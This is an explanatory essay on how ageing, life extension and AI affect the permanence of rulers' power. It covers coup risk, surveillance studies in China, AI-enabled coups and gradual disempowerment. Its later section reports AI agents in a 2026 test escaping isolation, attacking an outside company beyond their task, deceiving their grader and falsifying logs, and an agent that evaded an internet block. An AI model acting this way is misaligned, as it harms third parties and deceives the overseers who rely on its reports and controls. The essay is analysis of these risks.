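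A ruler's death therefore seems to give a country another draw from the pool of possible rulers, and the new ruler may be better or worse. This fits the earlier argument that turnover spreads risk but improves the average quality of rulers only if it removes bad ones faster than good ones, which natural death does not do.

### When supporters expect a death

Ageing can also make a ruler lose power before it kills him. In the earlier example of the ruler with 100 supporters, an illness that left him only two years to live meant he had to pay several times as much for their loyalty. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) explain why in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, using the concepts of the winning coalition, *W*, and the selectorate, *S*.

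If a supporter defects, his chance of a lasting place in the challenger's coalition is *W*/*S*. If he stays loyal and the ruler lives, he keeps his place for certain. If the ruler dies, he has to take his chance with a successor. His chance of keeping his place by staying loyal is therefore *h* + (1 − *h*)*W*/*S*, where *h* is the chance that the ruler lives through the next period. The ruler's advantage over a challenger is the difference between the two:

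advantage = *h*(1 − *W*/*S*)

Suppose the ruler needs 100 supporters from a pool of 1,000. If he has a 98% chance of surviving the period, his advantage is 0.88. If illness lowers that chance to 50%, his advantage falls to 0.45, so a ruler has good reason to hide his diagnosis.

To test this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith collected causes of death for 1,048 leaders who died in office or within ten years of leaving it, so they could separate chronic illnesses such as cancer, which a leader's inner circle would probably notice, from sudden ones. In the year of a death from chronic illness, a leader was nearly four times as likely as a healthy one to lose power to domestic opponents. For other natural deaths, the risk was about 2.5 times that of a healthy leader. Age itself had a smaller effect, with each extra ten years raising the risk by about 20%.

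The researchers worked backwards from obituaries, so nobody knows how much the supporters knew. Losing power may also shorten a sick person's life, through stress or worse medical care, which would produce some of the same pattern. But the difference between chronic and sudden illness is what we would expect if supporters desert a leader they can see is dying.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also found that economic growth was about one percentage point higher than usual in the year before a leader died of a chronic illness. If sick leaders fell because they governed badly, growth should have dropped. The researchers think sick leaders spend more and relax their control to keep support. This higher growth is hard to reconcile with the finding that growth falls as dictators get older, although gradual ageing and a terminal illness may affect a ruler's choices differently.

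Succession planning can weaken a ruler even when he is well. A named heir gives discontented officials someone to rally around, so most autocrats avoid naming one. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan tried to manage the problem by handing the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019 while keeping control of the Security Council. Tokayev forced him out of that post during mass protests in January 2022. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he appeared to be preparing his wife to succeed him. A ruler who never aged could avoid this problem by refusing to discuss succession.

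### How long would dictators last if they did not age?

Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, has tried to estimate how much ageing contributes to the removal of bad rulers. He combined databases of political leaders with measures of how authoritarian they were, and used the results to model a world in which rulers did not age. Their average time in power rose only from about 12 years to about 16. In an interview, Sandberg described this as a little model he had been playing around with. No published version seems to exist, so others can't check which rulers he included or how uncertain the result is.

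He used a Cox proportional hazards model, which divides a ruler's removal rate into two parts:

removal rate = baseline rate for his years in office × e^(*b* × age)

The baseline can take any shape. Sandberg found that a dictator's risk starts high, falls as he gets rid of competitors, stays fairly low for a time and then slowly rises. The number *b* measures how strongly the risk depends on age. If each decade of age raises the risk by 20%, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate, a ruler of 80 has about 1.7 times the risk he would have had at 50 after the same number of years in office. To model a ruler who does not age, one can keep his age constant and recalculate how long he would last.

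Sandberg explains the small figure of four years by pointing out that relatively few dictators die of natural causes. Most lose power to the dangerous people around them, and life extension wouldn't remove those people. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, only about 13% of leaders with the smallest winning coalitions left office by dying.

The model assumes that everyone else would go on behaving as they do now. The earlier evidence on rebellion suggests that rivals often wait for an old ruler to die. If he did not age, they might strike sooner or give up. His supporters would lose a reason to desert him, and he might be less willing to share power. In *Resilient leaders and institutional reform*, Besley, Persson and Reynal-Querol (2016) used data on leaders since 1875 and found that those less likely to lose office were also less likely to accept limits on executive power. One of their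 indicators of a secure leader was staying in office until death.

A simple Cox model also poses a technical problem, because it assumes that a given difference between rulers multiplies the risk by the same amount at every stage of a reign. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reject that assumption for their own data, because autocrats' risk falls with time in office while democratic leaders' risk stays nearly constant. Their main results on health held under a different model, so this may not have affected Sandberg's estimate much, especially if he analysed dictators separately.

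### The rare ruler who would never fall

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also researches the long-term future, found Sandberg's result only somewhat reassuring because he worries less about the average dictator than about the few who might hold power for an extremely long time. He doubts the existing data would show it if 2% of dictators could secure their rule for more than 1,000 years.

His doubt is reasonable. An average gain of four years could mean that every ruler stays four years longer. It could also mean that 2% of rulers stay 200 years longer and the rest gain nothing. The second world would be much more dangerous, for the same reason that a few durable rulers accounted for most of the years of rule in the earlier example. (If the 2% gained 1,000 years each, the average would rise by 20 years, so Sandberg's model plainly did not contain such rulers. The question is whether it could have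 detected them.)

When a ruler dies in office, we can't observe how long he would otherwise have kept power. Suppose two dictators die at 80 after ruling for 35 years. Had they lived, one would have lost power the following year and the other would have ruled for another thousand years, but their records would be identical. Statisticians call this problem censoring. They can estimate how much longer the two would have ruled by assuming that they faced the same risk of losing power as similar rulers who lived longer, but no ruler has lived long enough to provide evidence about what happens after a century in power.

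Natural death matters more for rulers who have already held power for a long time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz examined the 181 leaders of non-monarchical autocracies in power between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least 20 years, death was the most common way to leave office, accounting for 31% of exits, compared with 24% for revolts and 10% for coups. Among personalist rulers who had lasted that long, 40% died in office. Of these personalist rulers, half of those aged 65 or older died in office.

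If natural deaths account for 13% of rulers' exits from power and other risks stay the same, eliminating those deaths would lengthen the average time in power by about 15%. If they account for half of exits, it would double the average. Life extension would therefore prolong rule most for those who are hardest to remove by other means. Even without life extension, elderly personalist rulers who had held power for at least 20 years ended up ruling for 36 years on average.

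The 2% is hypothetical, and some evidence counts against it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that an autocrat's risk of losing power by a coup or revolution stays roughly constant over time, although his risk of removal by regular means falls steeply. If every autocrat faced a constant risk of 3% a year, only about 5% would last a century and practically none would last 1,000 years. A few rulers could still face a much lower risk than the average, so these data show only that very durable rulers must be rare, if they exist.

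### De Grey's answers to the fear of immortal tyrants

Aubrey de Grey, a biologist and prominent advocate of ending ageing, gives three reasons not to worry about immortal tyrants. Charles Rubin, a critic of the movement to overcome human limits with technology, describes and disputes them in The New Atlantis.

De Grey first points out that people could still kill a tyrant who did not age. Rubin replies that a ruler who expected to live for centuries would guard himself more carefully, and that an assassin with the same life expectancy would have more to lose by trying. Assassination is uncommon even now. Of the 1,108 leaders in Jones and Olken's data, 105 died in office, 28 of them by assassination. If a ruler's only remaining risk were a 0.5% yearly chance of assassination, he could expect to rule for 200 years. Assassination would probably keep a tyrant from living forever, but it might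 take a very long time to happen.

His next answer is that democracy will have spread before tyrants can benefit from longer lives. Rubin thinks nobody can know this, and he describes democracy's victory over tyranny in the twentieth century as narrow. *When Dictators Die* had already reported a "slow but steady authoritarian resurgence" by 2016. Democracy would help a great deal where it survived, since voters can remove a leader of any age, but it would not help people whose country was still a dictatorship when the treatment arrived.

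De Grey also suggests that one immortal tyrant may be better than a series of tyrants, because the next may be worse than the last. He gives the example of Lenin and Stalin. Rubin answers that a tyrant's character would not stay the same, and that absolute power would probably make him worse over time.

The evidence partly favours de Grey. Jones and Olken found no general tendency for growth to rise after a leader's death, and neither the leader's age nor his years in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall. But repression tends to increase late in long reigns, which supports Rubin. And even if successors were no better on average, de Grey's answer would not help people living under Stalin, who would rather take a chance on a successor.

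Some readers of Rubin's article thought he had exaggerated the danger. One argued that a tyrant with unlimited time would avoid risks and pursue his goals slowly. Rubin accepted that such a ruler might be more patient, but doubted that patience would make him less tyrannical. Some readers also expected technology to make tyranny harder to sustain, by helping people organise or spreading power more widely. Rubin pointed out that tyrants disrupt communication among their subjects, and another commenter noted that Iran's government had used video cameras and social media to identify and arrest protesters.

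A better defence of life extension is that its benefits would be enormous. Most of the roughly 60 million people who die each year die of diseases that become much more common with age. A cure for ageing would save people who resist tyrants as well as tyrants, and an immense number of people would die if it were delayed for decades. Cotton-Barratt does not deny this. He tentatively thinks that an ideal society would have abolished ageing, but that doing so might not improve ours until it can better handle the consequences. Sandberg thinks term limits would deal with much of the problem, at least in institutions willing to adopt them.

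### Ideas that spread as generations change

Death replaces whole generations as well as their rulers. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths become accepted because their opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with them. If he was right, and the same applies to moral and political ideas, a society without ageing could lock in its existing values even without a dictator.

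Suppose 30% of adults accept a new idea, 80% of each new generation accept it, and nobody ever changes their mind. If young adults replace 1.5% of the adult population each year, the idea will have majority support in about 35 years. If ageing ends and only 0.1% of adults die and are replaced by young adults each year, support will be about 32% after 40 years.

Persuasion can produce the same change without any deaths. If 2% of the remaining opponents changed their minds each year, support would rise from 30% to about 69% in 40 years. The danger from longer lives therefore depends on how often people change their minds.

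People sometimes change their minds quickly. Most geologists rejected or ignored the idea that continents move until the 1960s, then accepted it within about a decade. American support for same-sex marriage rose from about a quarter of adults in the mid-1990s to about 70% in the early 2020s, and it rose among older generations too. Generational replacement alone could not have produced this increase. Even if young people had replaced 1.5% of adults each year and all of them had supported same-sex marriage, support would have reached only about 50% after 25 years.

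Persuasion may not always work as well as it did in these two examples. Geologists had striking new evidence from the ocean floor, and many Americans learned that a friend or relative was gay. People may change their minds much more slowly when their income or status depends on an old belief, or when no new evidence is likely to appear. Sandberg considers the research mixed on whether science advances because older scientists die. He notes that some scientific revolutions have spread through universities without a change of staff.

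He nevertheless expects life extension to cause more trouble in universities than in dictatorships. A professor who never aged could keep getting better at teaching and at academic politics. A country with 3,000 professors who each hold their post for 30 years appoints about 100 new ones a year. If each stayed for 300 years, it would appoint about ten. Young scientists with better ideas might persuade many people and still be unable to get a laboratory. The same could happen in courts, companies and political parties.

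Continued births would offset part of the effect. If nobody died and the population grew by 1% a year, people alive at the start would be a minority after about 70 years. They might still own most of the property and hold most of the senior jobs, so their influence could last much longer than their majority.

It is also unclear why older people often hold on to old ideas. If the cause is physical ageing of the brain, a treatment that kept the brain young might also keep people more open to new ideas. If people instead become less willing to change because they have spent decades defending a position, longer lives could make them even less willing. Nobody has yet lived to 200 in good health, so there is no direct evidence of how such a long life would affect openness to new ideas.

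### Older rulers and the search for longer lives

Nyrup's *The Case Against Eternal Life* finds that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average age of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. He compares three possible explanations: medical advances have kept dictators alive for longer, dictators have become better at avoiding removal, or they were older when they took power. The first two fit the evidence better.

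Nyrup argues that older dictators bring lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. Regular elections and changes of government have prevented a similar rise in leaders' ages in democracies, even though leaders there have access to the same medicine or, usually, better. Longer lives have therefore led to older leaders only where nothing else reliably limits their time in office.

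Some current rulers are interested in living much longer. On 3 September 2025, a microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up a conversation between Vladimir Putin, then 72, and Xi Jinping, who were with Kim Jong Un. Xi mentioned predictions that people born this century might live to 150, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock*. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) reports that Putin suggested people could keep replacing their organs and perhaps achieve immortality.

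A private remark is weak evidence of a plan, and Russia has spent little on life extension. Novaya Gazeta Europe calculated that the Russian Science Foundation, a state-run funding body, had given about €1.8 million to research on ageing since 2021, up from €215,000 in the previous five years. The total since 2021 is less than 0.5% of what the foundation granted in 2024 alone. Putin also announced a larger national project in 2024 that includes organ printing and measures of biological age. Experts who spoke to the news outlet Meduza doubted that the project could meet its aims.

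Putin's proposed method is not promising either. Semafor notes that ageing affects the whole body, so repeated liver transplants would not stop it. Blood vessels, the immune system and the brain would continue to age, and replacing the brain would mean replacing the person. Semafor considers gene therapies and drugs that reduce genetic damage more promising, along with severe calorie restriction, though most of the evidence that eating less lengthens life comes from animals.

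As of 2026, no proven treatment stops people from ageing. The longest reliably recorded human life is 122 years, so even Xi's figure of 150 would require a large advance. But a modest extension of life is much easier to imagine than an end to ageing, and the two would have very different political effects.

A person's risk of death doubles every six to seven years, so a drug that halved the risk at every age would add only six to seven years to a typical life. Adding 20 years would require cutting the risk to about an eighth. If ageing ended, the risk would stop rising with age. Someone who kept a young adult's risk of about 0.1% a year could expect to live for another 1,000 years, though accidents, infections and violence would still kill people.

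Now suppose a ruler would otherwise die this year. A treatment might delay his natural death by exactly 20 years or prevent it altogether. The benefit to him depends on his yearly risk of losing power for other reasons:

| Yearly risk from other causes | Extra years in power if death comes 20 years later | Extra years in power if natural death never comes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 4% | 14 | 25 |
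| 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 |

Endless life would help a very secure ruler far more than 20 extra years would, but an insecure ruler would gain almost as much from the 20 years, because someone will probably remove him before they run out. Added decades would make long reigns more common, and might give some rulers time to strengthen their control before they died. Russian law already allows Putin to stay in office until 2036, when he will be 83, and another 20 healthy years could take him past 100. But death would still remove him, and his successor might choose differently. One person could rule for centuries only if ageing were almost ended, or if copies or uploads could take his place.

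### Who would get the treatment first

Rulers would probably be among the first to receive life-extending treatments. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite research showing that political elites tend to live as long as the best medicine of their time allows, even when most of their citizens die much younger. For that reason, they compare leaders' ages with life expectancy in Sweden rather than in the leaders' own countries. Rulers' family connections can also influence research. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, Putin's eldest daughter leads a state-funded project on cell renewal and longevity, with a grant that could be worth €308,000, more than most grants from the same foundation.

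How quickly everyone else got access would depend partly on the treatment. A cheap pill might spread within a few years, because other companies and countries could copy it. A treatment that required new organs, rare specialists and constant monitoring would be limited to a privileged few for longer. In that case, a ruler might outlive several generations of subjects who had never known another government. His rivals would have good reason to attack him while they were still young, or to steal the treatment.

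Besides prolonging his own life, a dictator could use life-extension treatment to keep his supporters loyal, by giving them access that others lack. Money is an imperfect reward because a general can move some of it abroad and live on it after he defects. But if he needed a new dose every year and only the palace could provide it, defecting would mean growing old.

Wide access to life extension would weaken that control, but it would not restore the turnover that death provides now. Rivals who did not age could wait much longer for a ruler to make a mistake. His generals could wait too, and after a century in their posts they might know one another well enough to organise a coup, or have too much to lose to try. Whether this made rulers more or less secure would depend on how much they still needed their generals.

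## How AI could replace the people a ruler depends on

A ruler who never aged would still need generals, clerks and informers, and any of them could turn on him. In their Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that institutions today can delegate work only to people, who usually have aims of their own. With AGI, an institution could automate every task its survival depends on. No government in 2026 is close to doing this, but a ruler can become much harder to remove by replacing only the people whose disobedience would hurt him most.

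### Soldiers who cannot refuse

In the earlier hypothetical army of 100 regiments, one refusal to fire on a crowd could spread until the whole army had refused. Suppose the ruler needs only 20 regiments to hold the capital and replaces those 20 with machines that always obey. The other 80 regiments can still refuse, but to save the protesters they would have to fight the machines, which takes far more courage and organisation than ignoring an order. Automating a fifth of the army could therefore remove most of the protection that disobedience used to give.

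Disobedience also guards against error. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that avoiding nuclear war required human control of nuclear weapons, and asks whether military AI could allow this kind of disobedience.

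According to the paper, commanders will probably adopt AI anyway, because it is faster and possibly cheaper, and because turning down a better weapon can look irresponsible. The paper suggests that each country might be safer if it insisted that its *adversaries* keep people in control of their weapons. A ruler who fears a mutiny more than a foreign war would have little reason to accept such a demand.

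### Officials and informers

A ruler's orders pass through officials who can delay them, ask for them in writing or send a copy to a journalist. AI systems that drafted and carried out the orders would do none of this unless designed to. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls the systems. Companies might enforce or ignore laws to suit their business, and authoritarian governments might use the systems to stifle dissent.

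Perfect enforcement could also obstruct legal reform, according to the same paper. In countries that banned sex between men, gay men could meet and campaign for repeal partly because the police caught only a few of them. If cameras and software had identified every offender, many campaigners would have been in prison.

A ruler who replaces officials with AI might also lose control to it. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes a government that keeps its ceremonies while real control passes to the systems that select what it reads. One example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically demanded repayment of supposed welfare debts and treated its own calculations as correct, so people had to prove they owed nothing. According to the paper, complaints would have overwhelmed a human bureaucracy much sooner, but automation let ministers continue a disastrous policy until its scale forced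 a Royal Commission.

An autocrat's mistakes could last longer because no Royal Commission would investigate them unless he appointed one. But an AI system would not share a minister's motive to hide a failed harvest to protect his career. Whether it reported the failure would depend on what its designers had trained it to do.

Surveillance used to require many people. At the Stasi's ratio of one spy for every 66 citizens, a country of 66 million would need a million spies, any of whom might warn a friend. Software can read messages and match faces without spies, but it still makes mistakes. Suppose 5,000 people in a country of 50 million are plotting against the government. A program that flags 90% of plotters and only 1% of everyone else produces a list of about 504,000 suspects, fewer than one in a hundred of whom are plotters. The ruler needs many investigators, or much better software,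 to work out whom to arrest. He could instead punish everyone on the list, but that would give half a million people a reason to hate him.

### What facial recognition did in China

Frantz and colleagues found that digital tools lower the risk of protest in dictatorships. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues provide more detailed evidence about one of these tools, facial recognition. They matched news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 to local governments' contracts with facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

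Police and other security agencies bought more of this technology in the three months after an episode of unrest. A one standard deviation increase in unrest was associated with an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Places with more unrest buy more facial recognition, so a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of protest. The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures, along with data on whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day, for combinations that predicted local unrest. The researchers then examined whether such weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

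A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. If a spell of such weather would normally have added eight episodes of unrest, it would have added about six with the extra AI and about four with both the extra AI and the extra cameras.

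AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no detectable effect, so the result is probably not just due to local governments being well run or modern. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small example of a government replacing people it had relied on.

The authorities could not control the weather, but they did choose how much AI to buy, and places that bought more may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The main estimate is also fairly imprecise, and its simplest version falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI. Fewer street protests would not protect its leaders from a plot within the party, and the study does not show whether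 the remaining police would obey an order to shoot.

Spending on repression also helped fund better technology. Two years after winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software than they otherwise would have, including programs for commercial customers.

### Seizing power and keeping it

Anyone planning a coup normally has to recruit soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or inform on the others. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A very small group, or even one person, might then be able to seize power, including in an established democracy.

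AI could replace the people a ruler depends on in at least three ways. A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him rather than the law. The leader of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that a government later adopts. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its superior planning, persuasion and hacking to gain power over everyone else.

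Some of these advantages would last longer than others. Exclusive access to the best AI might decide a struggle for power, but it would end once a rival caught up. Secret loyalty depends on surprise, which works only once. An AI workforce that obeys one man would keep protecting him after the coup for as long as it worked properly. A plotter with a brilliant AI adviser but no robots would still need people to patrol the streets, and could lose power in any of the ways that earlier rulers did.

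The danger of lock-in depends much more on keeping power than on seizing it. Suppose a plotter has a 10% chance of seizing power and, if he succeeds, a 10% chance each year of losing it. His plot gains him an average of one year in power. If AI doubles his chance of success, the average rises to two years. If AI instead leaves that chance at 10% but cuts his yearly risk of losing power to 0.1%, the average rises to 100 years.

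Someone already in office may not need a coup. He could win an election fairly and then automate the police, the tax office and the army one contract at a time, justifying each with a plausible budget saving. Because the change would be gradual, his opponents might never agree on when to resist.

For some time he would still depend on a few people, such as the engineers who maintain his AI systems, and their loyalty could be expensive. In the earlier example, a ruler with revenue of 100 million coins had to pay 100 supporters a total of 11 million a year. If he and any challenger needed only ten supporters, he would still have to pay about 10 million, because the challenger could offer each of the ten a fortune. He could stop paying only when he needed nobody, since a challenger would then have nobody to bribe. Until then, each of his few remaining supporters may be more dangerous to him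 than before.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power alone does not show that people have lost power permanently. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain how the concentrated power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. An account of an AI-enabled coup therefore also has to cover what happens after the coup.

### Losing power because nobody needs you

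People could also lose their influence without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states can't function without them. A company has to attract workers, and a government needs taxpayers who are healthy enough to earn. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

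AI could end a ruler's dependence on people even if no one wanted that result. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that lets AI decide. Students may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers even more reason to use AI. Companies that grow rich from automation can spend some of the money lobbying for laws that favour it, which makes it harder for people to protect their position through politics.

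Workers could quickly lose the bargaining power that comes from being able to strike. Imagine a factory that produces goods worth 100 coins a day and pays 60 of them in wages. When nobody can replace the workers, a strike stops the machines and costs the owner all 100 coins of output. If AI can keep three quarters of the factory running, the strike costs only 25 coins of output and saves 60 in wages, so the owner would gain from the workers leaving.

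Taxpayers would lose bargaining power for a similar reason. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If AI did most of the work, governments would collect most of their revenue from the companies that owned it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such governments to states funded by oil, which need little from their citizens. It proposes a tax on the use of AI and urges governments to pass it while they still have a reason to care about their citizens.

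Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it had strong parties, courts and a free press before it found oil. This suggests that existing institutions can survive, at least for decades, when a government no longer depends on its people economically, but it gives less hope to people who don't yet have such institutions.

The treatment of pensioners is another reason to doubt that governments care only about people who work. Most pensioners produce little that the state can tax, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. If votes are enough, a whole population could live on state support. But pensioners also have working relatives who want good pensions themselves, and the soldiers who would have to enforce an illegal pension cut have parents. Nobody knows whether elections would still constrain a government that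 needed neither workers nor soldiers.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable but own a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy and have little say in what it produces. In the worse one, AI systems or the businesses that run on them outbid people for land and energy, until many people can't afford basic necessities. They think that the loss of influence could become irreversible, that no one has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

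According to one argument, owners could lose control even if every AI system obeyed them, because an owner who put human welfare ahead of growth would lose out to owners who did not. This is convincing only while the competition continues. A government strong enough to stop the competition could choose to protect people's influence, but it would also be strong enough to ignore them.

Society could be locked in this way without the immortal tyrant people usually imagine. Ministers might still lose elections and companies might still go bankrupt, as long as none of these changes gave ordinary people any more influence.

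### Fortunes that no longer need able heirs

AI could also protect wealthy families from incompetent heirs. With a persistence coefficient of 0.75, each generation keeps 75% of the previous generation's advantage, so about 6% remains after ten generations. If AI managed the fortune well enough to raise the coefficient to 0.98, about 82% would remain.

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), expect investing talent to stop mattering, because anyone with the same budget could buy equally good AI advice. They also expect an end to "wealth churn", the replacement of old fortunes by those of new founders. Gomez found that this replacement contributed more than the growth of existing fortunes to the rising share of wealth held by the very richest Americans. But if machines start the new companies, the profits go to whoever already owns the machines.

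Overspending would be almost the only remaining limit on family fortunes. Trammell and Patel think families would try to remove this limit too, through trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital. It might be even harder to persuade an AI trustee to release the money than a human one.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a related essay in which everyone gets equally good advice, so everyone's wealth grows at the same rate and the ranking of rich and poor freezes. Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to widen, because some people save more than others. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and both earn 10% a year, but one spends 2% of its wealth each year and the other spends 4%. The thriftier family would be about six and a half times as rich as the other after a century, and more than 11,000 times as rich after 500 years.

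The rich may also earn higher returns, because they can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A poor investor's main hope of catching up would be to take large risks, which would bankrupt most of those who tried.

These effects would matter much less if capital continued to need workers, because extra equipment adds less when the number of workers stays the same. Suppose capital worth 100 coins earns 10% a year, or 10 coins, and doubling it lowers the return to 4%. The owners together now earn only 8 coins, while workers benefit from having more equipment. If the extra capital consisted of robots that could do any job, the return might fall only to 9%, and the owners would earn 18 coins.

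Trammell and Patel reject the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that accumulating capital has always tended to increase inequality, but think AI will make it true in future. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. By one estimate, full automation could push the coefficient to about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

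The economist Brian Albrecht responds to them in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He separates their claim that workers' share of income will fall to zero from their claim that a global progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He notes that the debate mixes several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

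Income from work could disappear without making anyone richer than anyone else if everyone owned an equal number of robots. Fortunes held in robots would also be less secure if the robots wore out quickly. An owner whose robots last five years has to replace a fifth of them every year, so an heir who overspent could lose everything within a decade.

Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, makes a more fundamental objection in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to imagine that AI will dominate everything while property laws stay the same. He also points out that people found new kinds of valuable work after most farming jobs disappeared. That precedent may not apply if AI can do the new jobs too, but his point about property is strong. Shares are worth something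 only while someone with power enforces ownership, so an investor who owns a million robots on paper depends on whoever actually controls them.

A state can also tax a self-sustaining fortune. In the example of the two families, an extra tax of 2% a year on the thriftier one would cancel its advantage. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could even become easier in a democracy, since the state would no longer have to reward hard work. But owners can move their capital abroad. At a 5% return, an investor who sends all new investment to a low-tax country needs about a decade to build up twice as much capital there as at home. At a 100% return, which they consider possible under full automation, it would take a year at most.

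### Whether the machines would obey

Everything so far assumes that AI does what its owner wants, but events in 2026 give a ruler good reason to doubt this. In July, the AI company OpenAI ran a cyber-security test on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened next. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI's offices for six days.

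OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, even though they recognised that this was beyond their task. A mistake in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. They were trying to deceive the program that marked their work, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program operated.

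These agents organised within days, unlike soldiers who wait to see whether anyone else will refuse. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to the others, and to gather information for the group, some took part in experiments that could ruin their own results. A ruler who replaced his army with AI agents to avoid a mutiny might find that they could organise one faster than human soldiers.

The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". A ruler checking on millions of automated officials would have the same difficulty.

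The agents were not trying to gain political power, so the attack is weak evidence that AI guards would overthrow anyone. But AI guards can be dangerous without seeking power. If a ruler rewarded his systems for reporting that the country was calm, falsifying the reports might be easier than calming the country.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was not clearly more obedient. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company cancelled a release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its authorised tasks or tell users accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI faced a trade-off between making the model persist with hard tasks and keeping it from unauthorised actions. A ruler with AI guards would face the same trade-off,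 since he would want guards that did not give up easily.

Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute compared the earlier GPT-6 Astra with two older models and found it more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours.

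These failures may not last. OpenAI's tests caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, and Finnveden and colleagues argue in the Forethought report that AI could eventually be more reliable than people. Its designers could test it in thousands of simulated crises, including fake opportunities to betray its owner, and might learn to read its reasoning directly. It would also lack the fear and ambition that lead human officials to defect.

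However, a ruler might not wait for AI systems to become reliable. A dictator who expects a coup next month may prefer unreliable AI to generals whose loyalty he doubts. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that relying on such AI for a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the coup's leader would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to control it at the same time.

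Relying on copies of one AI program adds a further risk. If each of 100 human guards has an independent 1% chance of turning traitor, they will almost never all do so at once. If the guards are instead 100 copies of one program with a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. A ruler could reduce this risk by using several different systems to watch one another, as long as they did not learn to cooperate as OpenAI's agents did.

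Even if a dictator lost power because his AI was unreliable, his subjects would not necessarily regain it. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if AI becomes ever more capable and nobody learns to align it, misaligned AI will probably rule instead.

### Rivals, suppliers and opponents

A ruler would rarely be the only person with advanced AI. His generals, foreign governments and large companies might have it too, and could use it to defend themselves or plot against him. If rivals stay roughly level, AI may make every side stronger without changing who can defeat whom. The danger is greatest when one side gets far ahead, or when rivals agree to help one another stay in power.

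AI also gives rulers new people to depend on. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a figure of 88% for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's combined share of companies' spending on, or use of, language models through outside services.

A ruler who rented AI from a company would depend on its managers and engineers, who could cut off his access. He could take over a domestic company more easily than a foreign one.

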